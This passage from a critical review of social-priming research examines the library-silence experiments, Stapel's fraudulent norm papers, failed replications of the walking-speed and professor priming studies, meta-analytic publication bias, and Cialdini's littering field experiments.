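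The library visitors recognised silence words 29 milliseconds faster than neutral ones, while the viewers were 2 milliseconds slower on silence words and the station visitors 16 milliseconds slower. This comparison within each group is fairer than comparing the groups on silence words alone, because the library visitors were also slightly quicker than the others on neutral words. Greater alertness alone would have made them quicker on both kinds of word by the same amount. Expecting a trip can't explain the difference, because the station visitors expected one too. Seeing a library wasn't enough either, since the viewers looked at the same picture for just as long.

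Comparing visitors with viewers doesn't fully rule out a mere association, because someone who is about to go to a library may just think about it more. "Quiet" would then come to mind for the same reason as "books" or "shelves". The experiment can't test this, because Aarts and Dijksterhuis made sure that none of the neutral words had anything to do with libraries. Adding a few words like "shelves" to the task would have helped to settle the matter. The researchers do discuss a similar objection, that an instruction to visit the library might "simply prime more nodes in memory", and reply that the picture had no effect on its own. They also cite an experiment by the psychologist Neil Macrae and colleagues, in which a picture of a woman brought stereotypes to mind when participants had to decide whether it showed a living thing, but not when they were checking it for a dot. That result fits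 the objection equally well, because it suggests that people recall more of what they know about anything when they think about what it is.

### Softer voices

Aarts and Dijksterhuis expected a more accessible norm to also change behaviour, partly because brain research suggested that thinking of an action sets off the same motor programs as performing it. They put 69 other students into the same three groups and asked them to read ten words aloud, supposedly to help design new communication systems. The words contained only soft sounds, and a headset held the microphone ten centimetres from each student's mouth.

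The library visitors spoke at 83.16 decibels on average, about 1.4 decibels more quietly than the library viewers (84.62) and the station visitors (84.48). This difference is small. Men were 3.2 decibels louder than women, and the analysis adjusted for this.

Thinking about a trip to the library might make people calmer or gloomier, which could lead them to speak more softly for reasons unrelated to norms. To check, Aarts and Dijksterhuis had the students rate their mood and arousal straight after reading the words. The groups didn't differ on either, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. The check is fairly convincing for mood but less so for arousal, because the three arousal questions hardly measured the same thing (their reliability was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect).

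The students sat in laboratory cubicles, where nobody was trying to read and the library norm didn't apply. They had no reason to lower their voices on purpose, which supports the claim that the effect was automatic. But because the norm didn't apply, they also weren't following it in any ordinary sense. The norm, or something else associated with libraries, affected their behaviour in a place where it had no use. The experiment doesn't show whether the same process keeps people quiet in real libraries, where librarians, other readers and the general hush also influence them.

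### Crumbs on a table

The restaurant experiment had two parts, a month apart. In the first part, students saw a series of pictures. Each appeared for less than half a second and was followed by a word or phrase for a way of behaving. The students had to say as fast as possible whether this was how one *should* behave in the place shown. For example, the correct answer for littering in a park was "no". Four of the 80 trials paired an exclusive restaurant with words such as "well-mannered" and "tidy". Aarts and Dijksterhuis treated a fast "yes" on those four trials as a sign of a strong link between the restaurant and good manners.

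A month later, 42 of these students came back for what they thought were unrelated tests. Each saw a picture of either the restaurant or a railway station and expected to visit the place shown. They then ate a crumbly biscuit at a clean table while a hidden camera filmed their hands. Two raters, who didn't know which picture each student had seen, counted how often the student cleared crumbs from the table, and they agreed almost perfectly. Among the 40 students who finished the task, those who had seen the restaurant cleared crumbs 1.79 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for those who had seen the station.

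This experiment extends the finding to a different norm, and the hidden camera provides a good measure of behaviour. But the counts are very low, at roughly 36 clearings against 12 with about 20 students in each group, so three or four unusually tidy people could account for most of the difference. Everyone also expected to visit the place they saw, so the experiment can't show that the plan to visit was necessary for restaurants.

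Among students who saw the restaurant, those who had responded faster a month before cleared more crumbs (response time and clearing correlated at −0.65). Among those who saw the station, the correlation was close to zero (−0.10). This is the best evidence that the strength of the link matters, because if quick responders were just tidier people, they should have cleared more crumbs in both groups.

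Aarts and Dijksterhuis say that the norm's accessibility, or how easily it came to mind, *mediated* the effect of the picture. For that to be true, the picture would have to change the norm's accessibility, and that change would have to alter behaviour. But they measured accessibility a month before the session with the picture and the biscuit, so the picture can't have affected their measurement. They found moderation, since the picture had more effect on some people than on others. To show mediation, they would have had to measure accessibility between the picture and the biscuit, and asking about manners at that point might well have made everyone tidier.

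A correlation from about 20 people is also imprecise, and by the usual formula the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.85. The students had already seen the same picture of the restaurant in a task that asked how one should behave there. Seeing it again may have reminded some of them of that question, perhaps especially those who had found it easy.

### The group that nobody tested

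Aarts and Dijksterhuis claim that a library affects people only if they plan to go there. The library experiments had three groups, but a proper test of this claim needs four, because there are two pictures and people either plan to visit or don't.

| Picture | Expecting to visit | Not expecting to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 524 ms; 83.16 dB | 568 ms; 84.62 dB |
| Railway station | 578 ms; 84.48 dB | Not tested |

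Aarts and Dijksterhuis deny that a library brings silence to mind in people who are merely looking at it. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no group that saw the station and expected no trip. If such a group would have taken about 575 milliseconds to recognise silence words, they are right. But suppose that seeing the library speeds up recognition by 54 milliseconds whether or not people plan to go there, and that expecting a trip to anywhere speeds it up by 44. The missing group would then have taken 622 milliseconds, the other three groups would have had exactly the times they did, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis would be wrong.

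They are probably right about word recognition, since 622 milliseconds looks too slow. Every group recognised the neutral words in 553 to 566 milliseconds, and people with no library on their minds have no obvious reason to find "quiet" so much harder than "large". The voices are harder to judge. The same reasoning would put the missing group at 85.94 decibels, which is possible, and the voice test had no equivalent of the neutral words for comparison. Aarts and Dijksterhuis didn't record anyone's voice before showing the pictures, so nobody knows how loudly these students normally spoke.

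### Small samples and narrow margins

A *p value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no effect. Psychologists conventionally count a result as significant when its p value is below .05. Aarts and Dijksterhuis report p values just under .04, .04 and .03 for the main tests in the three experiments.

It is surprising that all three experiments worked, given that each had only about 17 to 23 people per group. If the true effects were half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call medium, three simple comparisons of this size would all reach significance less than one time in twenty. If the effects were 0.8 standard deviations, which they call large, all three would reach significance about one time in three. So either the effects are large, or Aarts and Dijksterhuis were lucky, or they made other attempts that they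 didn't publish.

In the word-recognition experiment, the evidence for the key difference between library visitors and library viewers is also weaker than reported. The viewers' times varied about twice as much as the other groups', but the standard analysis assumes equal variation. Without that assumption, the published averages and spreads give a p value of about .05, rather than the reported value of just under .03.

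Replication Index's *Replicability Audit of Ap Dijksterhuis* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, examined Dijksterhuis's most cited papers and concluded that few of them contained credible evidence. Dijksterhuis commented beneath the post that he and his colleagues had routinely reported only the experiments that gave the desired result. They had also occasionally left out conditions with odd results, and they had no fixed rule for dealing with unusually slow or fast reaction times. He advised treating much of the work from before 2010 with caution.

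His comment doesn't mention the library study. He also said that he could vouch only for papers on which he was the first author, and Aarts is the first author of this one. So it would be unfair to assume that the researchers ran the missing fourth group and dropped it, or that they hid failed experiments. But such practices tend to produce sets of small studies that all succeed by a narrow margin, as these three did, and these studies date from the period he was describing.

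### The wish to conform

In the later experiments by Aarts and colleagues, planning a library visit made quiet behaviour more accessible only when people's tendency to conform was active. This partly answers the objection about books and shelves. If students recognised "quiet" faster just because they were thinking about a library, it shouldn't matter whether they cared about fitting in. Conformists might also differ from other people in other ways, such as spending more time in libraries, but one of the two experiments reduces this concern by priming conformity instead of only measuring it.

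The same finding makes it harder to say that the environment activates the norm automatically. "Automatic" can mean unintended, unconscious, effortless or impossible to stop, and a process can have some of these features without the others. Aarts and Dijksterhuis claim a fairly modest combination, which they call "unintended goal-dependent automaticity". The later experiments added to the requirements, which now include a plan to visit, a strong link between the place and the behaviour, and a wish to do what others expect.

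A process with so many requirements can still be unintended, but it is very different from a reflex, and the setting contributes less than phrases such as "environmental control" suggest. A person who doesn't care what others think can apparently look at a library and plan to go there without thinking of silence. This seriously limits attempts to change behaviour by changing surroundings, because the people who most need reminding of a norm may be the ones the surroundings don't affect.

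### Norms and habits

Most students have been quiet in libraries hundreds of times, so the experiments may only show the effect of habit. In an earlier paper, *Habits as knowledge structures* (2000), Aarts and Dijksterhuis found that the goal of travelling to the university brought cycling to mind automatically, but only in people who regularly cycled there.

They think that norms and habits work in a similar way once they exist, since in both cases a goal sets off a behaviour, but that the link is formed differently. People form habits through their own experience. Someone tries ways of getting to the university, finds that the bicycle works best, and uses it until the goal alone brings it to mind. Her neighbour may do the same with the bus. Situational norms are shared, so people can learn them second-hand. People may need to practise the behaviour, such as lowering their voices, but they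 can do that anywhere.

If this is right, the number of times people have visited a place should change the effect of its picture when that effect comes from habit, but not when it comes from a norm. In the voice experiment, students had been to the library about three times in the past month on average, and the effect was no stronger in those who went more often. But all of them had been at least once, so the experiment did not test people without experience. Partly to address this, Aarts and Dijksterhuis used an exclusive restaurant in the later experiment, since fewer students would know one. The number of visits again made no difference.

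This evidence is weak, however, because it consists of two failures to find a difference in small samples. Only ten of the students in the restaurant experiment had not visited an exclusive restaurant in the past month. About five of them would have seen the restaurant picture, and some of those five had presumably visited an exclusive restaurant earlier. The students reported an average of 1.43 visits in that month, which is high for students and suggests that they interpreted "exclusive" loosely. A better test would use a place that participants have only heard about, such as a courtroom or a monastery.

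#### Loud voices and sports stadiums

Another laboratory adapted the voice experiment to study habits, and included all four groups. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *How do habits guide behavior?*, reasoned that people who often go to sports stadiums get into the habit of talking loudly there. They recorded 102 students introducing themselves, to measure how loudly each one normally spoke, and told half of them that they would visit the campus stadium later. The students then searched photographs of either stadiums or kitchens for a hidden boot, and said "boot" into a microphone when they found it.

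Regular stadium-goers spoke more loudly when they were looking at stadiums, whether or not they expected to visit one. Among students looking at kitchens, how often they went to stadiums made no difference. The instruction had worked, because students who expected to go to the stadium were keener to come across as loud, but they didn't speak any louder. Neal and colleagues also report a hint that expecting a visit mattered for people with moderately strong habits (p = .08), but the figures they give for this test are inconsistent with one another, so it deserves little weight.

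This result is nearly the reverse of the library result, where the plan mattered and the number of visits didn't. Both could be correct, perhaps because practice lets a place trigger a habit directly, while a norm comes to mind only when it is relevant to what a person is about to do. Shouting at a match also isn't much of a norm, since few spectators mind if the person next to them is quiet. But keeping quiet in libraries is surely a habit for many students as well as a norm. If the stadium result holds for that habit too, the library picture should have made the most frequent library users speak more softly even if they weren't planning to go. Aarts and Dijksterhuis don't report whether it did.

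The stadium result challenges the cycling study more directly, since that study concluded that habits depend on goals. Neal and colleagues think another of their experiments explains the disagreement. They flashed words at 53 students too briefly to be read, then measured how fast the students recognised "running" and "jogging". Students with stronger running habits were faster after the name of the place where they usually ran, but not after words for their reasons for running. Yet these students *said* that their goals strongly influenced their running, and they were somewhat quicker to judge that running served those goals. These judgements were unrelated to how strongly goals and running were linked in the recognition task. The cycling study relied on quick judgements about how to travel, so it may have measured people's beliefs about why they cycle rather than what prompts them to cycle.

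The statistics here are no stronger than those from the library. The p value was .05 for the place names and .03 for the main stadium result. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) later reached the same conclusion from data on action slips, in which people do the habitual thing although they meant to do something else. They found that habitual responses become active regardless of goals, though habits and goals can work together. They also warn that the opposing view can become impossible to refute, because a theorist can always suppose that some goal was at work. The same problem applies to norms, since if a library did quieten people who had no plan to visit, someone could attribute it to a general goal of behaving well.

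### No direct replication

No one appears to have published a direct replication of any of the three experiments in *The Silence of the Library*. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) do not discuss one in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, their review of 70 close replications of related work. None of the 52 replications by independent teams in that review succeeded. *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) is one of Diederik Stapel's fraudulent papers, so its apparent confirmation and extension of the library findings provides no support for them.

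The stadium experiment by Neal and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They copied the invented trip exactly and found that it made no overall difference to how loudly people spoke. But they changed the place and the behaviour, and they were studying a habit, so this is not a failed replication. The claim that planning a visit activates a norm therefore still depends on a few small experiments from the laboratories that proposed it.

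## Fabricated data, replications and meta-analyses of priming

Between 2008 and 2011, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, his doctoral student Janneke Joly and Siegwart Lindenberg published several papers that seemed to give the library experiments good support, but most of them were later found to contain fraudulent data. The papers used pictures of libraries, restaurants and celebrities to bring norms to mind.

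Young whistleblowers exposed Stapel in 2011, when he was a professor at Tilburg University. He had filled in questionnaires himself and adjusted figures that didn't suit him, according to Univers' *Fraudulent research Diederik Stapel still often cited* (2022). Tilburg dismissed him, and three committees, one for each university where he had worked, then examined his 137 publications. In a 2013 letter to *The Psychologist*, Levelt and the other two chairs, Pieter Drenth and Ed Noort, counted 55 fraudulent papers and ten more with serious evidence of fraud. Ten dissertations by his students were also at least partly fraudulent.

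### Stapel's papers on norms

In *Silence and Table Manners* (2008), the paper closest to the library study, Joly and colleagues reported that people rated norms such as being quiet as more important when they expected to visit the place they were looking at. Signs of other people, such as a glass of wine on a table, supposedly had a similar effect. A second study reported the same pattern for people's intentions to follow the norms.

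Joly and Stapel (2009), in *Staff, miter, book, share*, claimed that symbols could activate norms too. Dutch children associate Saint Nicholas with sharing, and in two studies they supposedly gave away more sweets after seeing his mitre, book and staff than after seeing a dwarf. In a third study, these symbols supposedly made children view sharing more favourably, and the Toys R Us logo made them view it less favourably.

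The third paper, *The Norm-activating Power of Celebrity* (Lindenberg, Joly and Stapel, 2011), described four experiments in which students saw a celebrity endorse the norm against littering. The endorsement supposedly strengthened that norm and others about cleanliness, but not unrelated norms. The effect reportedly vanished if the celebrity's career was in decline, and didn't depend on whether students identified with the celebrity.

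In *Coping with Chaos* (*Science*, 2011), Stapel and Lindenberg claimed that litter, or a broken-up pavement and an abandoned bicycle, made people stereotype and discriminate more because disorder increased their need for structure. This paper is easy to confuse with the Dutch field experiments on graffiti and litter, which Lindenberg ran with other colleagues, without Stapel.

The Noort committee found fraud in the first three, which date from Stapel's time at Groningen, and the Levelt committee found fraud in the *Science* paper.

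| Paper | Who collected the data | What the committee found | Stapel's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joly and colleagues, 2008 | Stapel managed it; Joly collected a small part | Strong signs of faked data, with many duplicated cases | Not sure whether it was fraudulent |
| Joly and Stapel, 2009 | Stapel managed part; Joly collected the rest | Strong signs of manipulated and faked data | Fraudulent |
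| Lindenberg, Joly and Stapel, 2011 | Stapel managed it | Strong signs that someone had faked data to construct more data sets | Not sure whether it was fraudulent |
| *Coping with Chaos*, 2011 | Stapel, supposedly at a station | The data collection was fake | Fraudulent |

A duplicated case is a participant whose answers exactly match another participant's. With a short questionnaire, this sometimes happens by chance. But when it happens many times in one data set, someone probably copied rows to make the sample bigger or the result stronger.

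For the first three papers, Stapel gave Joly results to analyse. The papers also formed three chapters of her 2008 dissertation, *People on Our Minds*, and the committee found fraud in all three. *The 39 retractions*, on Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that the inquiry cleared Stapel's doctoral students of any wrongdoing. *Science*'s retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Science drops other shoe in Stapel case, retracts recent paper on chaos* (2011), states that Lindenberg was "in no way involved in the generation of the data". The notice for the celebrity paper says that neither co-author knew what Stapel had done, and the notice for the Saint Nicholas paper, in Retraction Watch's *Diederik Stapel notches retractions 29, 30, and 31* (2012), says the same about Joly.

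The journals have retracted all four papers, which are among the 58 retracted publications listed in Wikipedia's *Diederik Stapel*. The papers still circulate, however. A website on community-based social marketing, whose readers design environmental campaigns, presents the abstract of *Silence and Table Manners* without mentioning the retraction. According to Univers, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that scientists had cited Stapel's disputed work more than 115 times in the previous five years.

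#### The paper that survived

The Noort committee also examined a fifth paper by the same three people and did not establish fraud. In Stapel, Joly and Lindenberg (2010), *Being there with others*, participants looked at a library after a task that did or did not bring other people to mind. Thinking of other people made participants rate silence in libraries as more important, and the effect was stronger when they thought of people who mattered to them than when they thought of people in general. The paper has not been retracted.

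It would still be unwise to rely on the study. The committees were looking for proof of fraud, and the absence of proof doesn't make a study good. Levelt and his fellow chairs say that most of Stapel's publications, fraudulent or not, showed other malpractice, especially designs, analyses and reports slanted towards confirming the hypothesis. The study's outcome was also only a rating of how important a norm is, so even a sound result wouldn't show that anyone would be quieter.

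#### What the theories lost

Lindenberg's theory lost more evidence than the library claim did, because the papers had seemed to show that a place, a symbol or a person could strengthen people's sense that they ought to follow norms.

They also concerned how far activation spreads. In the celebrity paper, it supposedly spread only to other norms of cleanliness, which would fit a network of linked norms. In *Silence and Table Manners*, it supposedly spread beyond the norms of the place in the picture, which would better fit a general goal of behaving appropriately. Because of the fraud, the tension between these results is no reason to adopt a more complicated theory, though someone who didn't know about the fraud might propose one.

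Stapel's fraud is poor evidence about anyone else's work. When social psychologists complained that the committees had singled out their field, Levelt and the other chairs replied that Stapel's publications could not represent the field, and that a comparison would probably have found similar faults in other sciences. But they thought it remarkable that 70 co-authors, the reviewers of leading journals and 18 doctoral examination committees had noticed almost nothing. We can judge whether other priming results are reliable by what happened when people repeated the experiments.

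### Old age and walking speed

The best-known study of priming and behaviour is a 1996 experiment by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows. Participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences, and some were given words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". These participants then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others as they left. If words about old age can slow people down without their knowledge, it seems plausible that a picture of a library can make them speak more quietly.

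Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many people as in the original two studies combined. The original researchers had timed people with a stopwatch, but Doyen and colleagues hid infrared sensors in the corridor, 9.75 metres apart. They also kept the task in a sealed envelope, so the experimenter in the room didn't know which version a student had. Students took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance after words about old age and 6.39 seconds after neutral words, so there was no sign of the effect.

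Doyen and colleagues then suspected that the original experimenters might have known which participants had seen the words about old age, and unintentionally influenced them. To test this, they recruited ten new experimenters and told them which of their participants had received the words. They spent an hour persuading five of the experimenters that the words would slow people down, and the other five that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as that experimenter had been led to expect. The experimenters also timed people with a stopwatch, because they believed the sensors were unreliable.

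| What the experimenter expected | Words | Sensors | Experimenter's stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Old age | 6.95 s | 7.25 s |
| Slower walking | Neutral | 6.52 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Old age | 6.07 s | 5.80 s |
| Faster walking | Neutral | 6.01 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected slowness, the words about old age slowed people down, even according to the sensors. When experimenters expected speed, the sensors detected no difference, but the stopwatches showed the difference they expected. These experimenters had apparently stopped the watch early for people who had seen the words about old age and late for everyone else. Experimenters also affected people who had seen only neutral words, who walked half a second faster when the experimenter expected speed.

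Doyen and colleagues conclude that priming is real but needs help from the experimenter's expectations. The evidence that it is real is thin. The experimenters who expected slowness knew which participants had seen the words about old age, so they could have treated those participants differently, and that treatment alone could have slowed them down. The experiment was also small, like the studies Doyen and colleagues criticise, with 50 participants and only five experimenters holding each belief. The first experiment deserves more weight because it had more participants and its experimenters didn't know who had seen the words.

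The raters in the restaurant experiment didn't know which picture each student had seen. This keeps their expectations from biasing the crumb count, but an experimenter who does know can still influence the student by behaving a little more formally.

### Professors and hooligans

The second famous result is Dijksterhuis's own. In 1998 he and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a general-knowledge quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (2013) later reported nine experiments that found no effect. Dijksterhuis and colleagues replied that the procedures differed in ways that might matter. For example, the original participants took the quiz alone, but some of the replications tested people in groups.

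Dijksterhuis then helped to design a test that would answer such objections. He and his colleagues ran the experiment twice more and found a smaller difference, of 2 to 3 points, which came entirely from the men. The new project's leaders used his procedure, and he reviewed the quiz questions. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. In a project of this kind, many laboratories agree on the method and analysis beforehand and publish the outcome whatever it is.

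Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as if they were a typical professor or a typical hooligan. They then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, supposedly for a different researcher. Forty laboratories in 19 countries took part, and 23 met every requirement, including at least 25 men and 25 women in each group. Among the 4,493 students in those 23 laboratories, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the hooligan group. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.71 to 1.00, so any real effect is probably no more than a third of one question. Neither men nor women showed an effect. Only two laboratories found a difference that was clearly not zero, and in both the hooligan group did better. Across all 40 laboratories, with 6,454 students, the difference was −0.02 points.

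O'Donnell and colleagues did find one result that favours priming. Afterwards, 63% of students said there could be a link between the writing task and the quiz. Among the rest, those primed with professors scored about 2 points higher, close to what Dijksterhuis had found in his own repeats. Many researchers think that priming works only on people who don't notice it, so this might be the true effect, hidden in the full sample by the students who suspected a link.

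There are reasons to doubt this. The students answered the question about the link after the quiz, so their answers could have depended on what they had written about and how well they thought they had done. Selecting people by those answers undoes the random assignment, so the remaining students in the professor and hooligan groups may differ for other reasons. By arithmetic, the suspicious majority must have done about one point worse after writing about a professor than after writing about a hooligan. That could be a real reversal in people who see through the task, but it could as easily be noise. Across all 40 laboratories, the effect among unsuspicious students was smaller, at 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero.

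Neither experiment involved norms, which limits what they imply. Anyone can lower their voice to behave appropriately, but behaving appropriately doesn't help anyone answer a quiz question. The professor study also had nothing like the plan to visit that Aarts and Dijksterhuis require. But Aarts and Dijksterhuis based the voice experiment on the same general idea, that having a behaviour in mind makes people more likely to perform it.

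### Why original authors succeed more often

Mac Giolla and colleagues show that the problem extends far beyond these two. They reviewed replications of 49 findings, and in 94% of them the effect was smaller than in the original study. The results also varied enormously depending on who ran the replication.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average *d* (95% interval) |
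|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Joseph Cesario, Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack have defended priming by arguing that it depends heavily on context, in ways nobody yet fully understands. A word that suggests slowness to students in New York may not do so in Brussels, and an experimenter with years of practice may create conditions that a written protocol leaves out. On this view, a failed replication is uninformative, because some unknown difference could always have caused it.

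Priming should vary with what people associate with the prime. A picture of a library would be unlikely to make people quiet in a country where libraries are noisy. But defending the original findings this way makes them useless. Daniel Simons, whom Mac Giolla and colleagues cite, argues that if only one team can produce an effect, under conditions it can't specify, the effect adds little to our knowledge. If the conditions were so delicate, it would also be strange that the original researchers found them so often at the first attempt.

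Defenders also point to *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea with a different method. *Social Priming Improves Cognitive Control in Elderly Adults* reports that Stroebe and Strack count several successful ones for both the walking study and the professor study. Replication Index replies that such lists mean little when researchers suppress unfavourable results. Conceptual replications are particularly open to this because researchers can count a success as support for the theory but blame a failure on the new method and leave it unpublished.

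The independent failures don't represent priming research as a whole either. Researchers tend to repeat findings that are famous or hard to believe, so a duller, more plausible effect, as the library effect could be, may never be retested. Still, 52 failures with an average effect so close to zero make it unreasonable to assume that an effect of this type is real when it hasn't been retested.

### Averages and missing studies

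A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Meta-analyses have mostly supported priming. Evan Weingarten and colleagues published one in 2016 on experiments that showed people words and then measured their behaviour. The average effect was 0.33, which *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* describes as reliable but relatively small. Dai and colleagues published a larger one in 2023. In a passage quoted by Mac Giolla and colleagues, they concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon" and survives the most advanced methods for detecting bias.

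Weingarten and colleagues also found larger effects when people valued the behaviour or goal that the words suggested. This fits Eitam and Higgins's view of activation. It also lends some support to Aarts and Dijksterhuis, whose participants supposedly had a goal that made the library relevant. But their library claim is about a goal people are pursuing at the moment, which is different from valuing something in general.

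#### How an average can mislead

Averages of published studies can overstate an effect, because journals prefer significant results and researchers often don't write up the others. This *publication bias* can even make a prime seem to work when it has no effect. Suppose that researchers test such a prime on two groups of 20. The difference between the groups will be significant only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations. About one experiment in 40 will reach this threshold by chance in the predicted direction, and these experiments will show an average effect of roughly 0.75. If they make up two fifths of the published studies, and the others average zero, the average effect in a meta-analysis will be 0.3.

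A defender could fairly reply that this requires an implausible number of missing studies, since researchers would have to run about 1,600 experiments to get 40 significant results by luck. But someone who measures several outcomes, drops a condition that looks odd and tries different ways of handling slow responses will get a significant result much more often than one time in 40. Dijksterhuis has said that he and his colleagues used to do some of these things. Fairly ordinary research habits could therefore produce an average like Weingarten's without fraud or a huge number of unpublished studies.

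Statisticians have ways of correcting for unpublished studies. One approach uses the fact that small studies reach significance only if they find large effects. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, the analyst estimates what a perfectly precise study would have found and treats that as the true effect. Another models how likely a study was to be published given its result. Both require assumptions about how researchers and journals behave, and nobody can check these directly.

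van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, show how much depends on the choice. They reanalysed studies of whether reminders of religion make people behave better towards others, a question close to norm activation. A correction of the first type suggested that publication bias accounted for the entire effect. A correction that modelled the bias in a Bayesian way suggested that a real effect remained. The data were the same, so meta-analysis alone couldn't settle the question.

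The same dispute has arisen over priming at work. In *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) defend an earlier meta-analysis which found that cues such as achievement-related words and pictures had a moderate effect on employees' behaviour. They report that an independent researcher judged the influence of publication bias negligible. They were responding to David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo's *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021). Some laboratory replications have also failed, including the two in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*.

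The professor study is a rare case where these methods can be compared with a direct test. In 2017 the psychologist Daniël Lakens analysed 18 p values from 16 published studies of professor priming. If an effect is real, very small p values should be more common than ones just under .05, and he concluded that the studies did contain evidence of an effect. A year later the 23 laboratories found no effect, which O'Donnell and colleagues call somewhat surprising given Lakens's analysis. His analysis may have failed because it assumes that researchers selected their results in fairly simple ways. Whatever the cause, the published studies passed a test for bias but did not predict what would happen when other people ran the experiment. This is a good reason to trust the large replications over Dai and colleagues' average.

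### Two kinds of evidence in the library study

The library study's two results, faster recognition of words about silence and softer voices, belong to types of priming with very different records.

People recognise a word faster after a related one, and this is one of psychology's most dependable effects. *Priming of Social Distance*, which reports a failure to replicate a social priming effect, notes that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated the word-recognition effect. It is easier to replicate because each person responds to many related and unrelated words, so researchers can compare people with themselves and random variation largely averages out. None of the 70 replications in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review is evidence against the effect, because the review excluded experiments that measured only accessibility.

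This record only partly supports the library result, though. In a typical word experiment, people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" whether or not they plan to see a doctor. The students who looked at the library without planning to visit it showed no such effect. Perhaps the association had faded by the time they reached the word task, and a plan to visit kept it active in the others. That is reasonable, but it is an additional claim, and the only evidence for it is a comparison between small groups of students who each saw four words about silence. So thinking of libraries can almost certainly bring quietness to mind, but it is only plausible that planning a visit causes this.

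The findings on softer voices and cleared crumbs are the same kind of result as those on walking speed and quiz scores, which have a dismal replication record. That record doesn't refute the voice and crumb findings, since nobody has repeated those experiments. But if the true effect were the defenders' own average of 0.33, three experiments this small would all succeed less than one time in a hundred. Aarts and Dijksterhuis could reply that their effect is larger than average because they gave people a relevant goal. That may be so, but an effect that large should be easy for other laboratories to find.

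A proper test would include the missing fourth group. If planning to visit the library has an effect of 0.33 and nothing else has an effect, the test would need about 290 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the plan and the picture work only in combination. The total would be roughly 1,150 people, each reading ten words into a microphone, which is about a quarter of the number who took the quiz in the professor replication.

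## Field experiments on littering

The littering experiments of 1990 avoid some of the weaknesses of the library studies. Cialdini and colleagues ran them in places where the norm applied, on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The measure was simply whether a person dropped a piece of paper. The five experiments had 1,367 participants in total.

### A dropped leaflet

The first experiment took place in a hospital's multi-storey car park. The researchers either cleaned the floor or covered it with leaflets, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. About five seconds after stepping out of the lift, each of 139 visitors met a student-aged accomplice, who either just walked past or dropped a large leaflet on the way. The visitors then found a copy of the same road safety leaflet under their windscreen wiper, partly blocking their view. There were no bins, so they had to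 take it into the car or litter.

When the accomplice just walked past, 14% of people littered on the clean floor and 32% on the dirty one. When he dropped a leaflet, the figures were 6% and 54%. Cialdini and colleagues think that the falling leaflet made people look at the floor and notice whether most others had littered.

Littering on the dirty floor may have risen from 32% to 54% simply because people copied the accomplice. The fall from 14% to 6% on the clean floor is more interesting, because imitation should have produced a rise there too. People might also have thought that one more leaflet would do little damage once the accomplice had spoiled the clean floor, which should have increased littering as well. But the fall was from seven people out of 50 to two out of 31, which is far from statistically significant. The rise on the dirty floor was not significant either.

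Cialdini and colleagues rely instead on the *interaction*: litter on the floor affected people's behaviour more when they saw someone drop a leaflet. They report a result so strong that chance would produce it about once in 200,000 experiments. The published percentages don't support this, because a standard test of the interaction gives a p value of about .04 or .08, depending on whether one compares percentages or odds. The reported result was probably so strong because the test also counted the effect of a dirty floor on its own, which nobody disputes.

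### One piece of litter

If attention explains the fall in littering, a single piece of litter on a clean floor should be conspicuous enough to cause it, even if nobody sees a person littering. Further pieces should then increase littering, because they make it look as if people usually litter there.

In the second experiment, 358 visitors to an amusement park each received a leaflet about the evening's show. They turned a corner onto a 55-metre path with no bins, where the researchers had left 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the same leaflets. On the clean path, 18% of people littered, compared with 10% when there was one leaflet on the ground and about 40% when there were eight or more. Cialdini and colleagues had predicted this tick-shaped curve, and their test for it was significant. But they acknowledge that a steady rise could also have made the test significant, and the dip from 18% to 10%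 was not significant by itself.

They therefore ran a larger experiment with a more conspicuous piece of litter. In the lobby of a women's dormitory, 484 residents found a flier in their mailboxes. The researchers had removed the bins and left the floor either clean, with only the hollowed-out end of a watermelon on it, or with the watermelon among plenty of other litter. When the floor was clean, 10.7% of the women dropped the flier, compared with 3.6% when there was only the watermelon and 26.7% when there was plenty of litter. This time the dip with the lone watermelon was significant (p < .01).

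The dip in littering is the best evidence in the series against simple imitation. Someone who copies others, however weakly, should be at least as likely to litter after seeing that another person has littered as after seeing that nobody has. The damage explanation fails for the same reason.

However, the finding depends on very few people. Sixteen of 149 women littered on the clean floor and seven of 193 littered near the watermelon. If three more women had littered near the watermelon, the p value would have been just above .05. A piece of watermelon on a lobby floor is also strange, and could affect people for reasons unrelated to what most others do. Cialdini and colleagues mention that people might want to distance themselves from the kind of person who would leave it there. They also accept that a single piece of litter may remind people that society objects to littering, in which case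 the injunctive norm, not the descriptive one, would have reduced littering.

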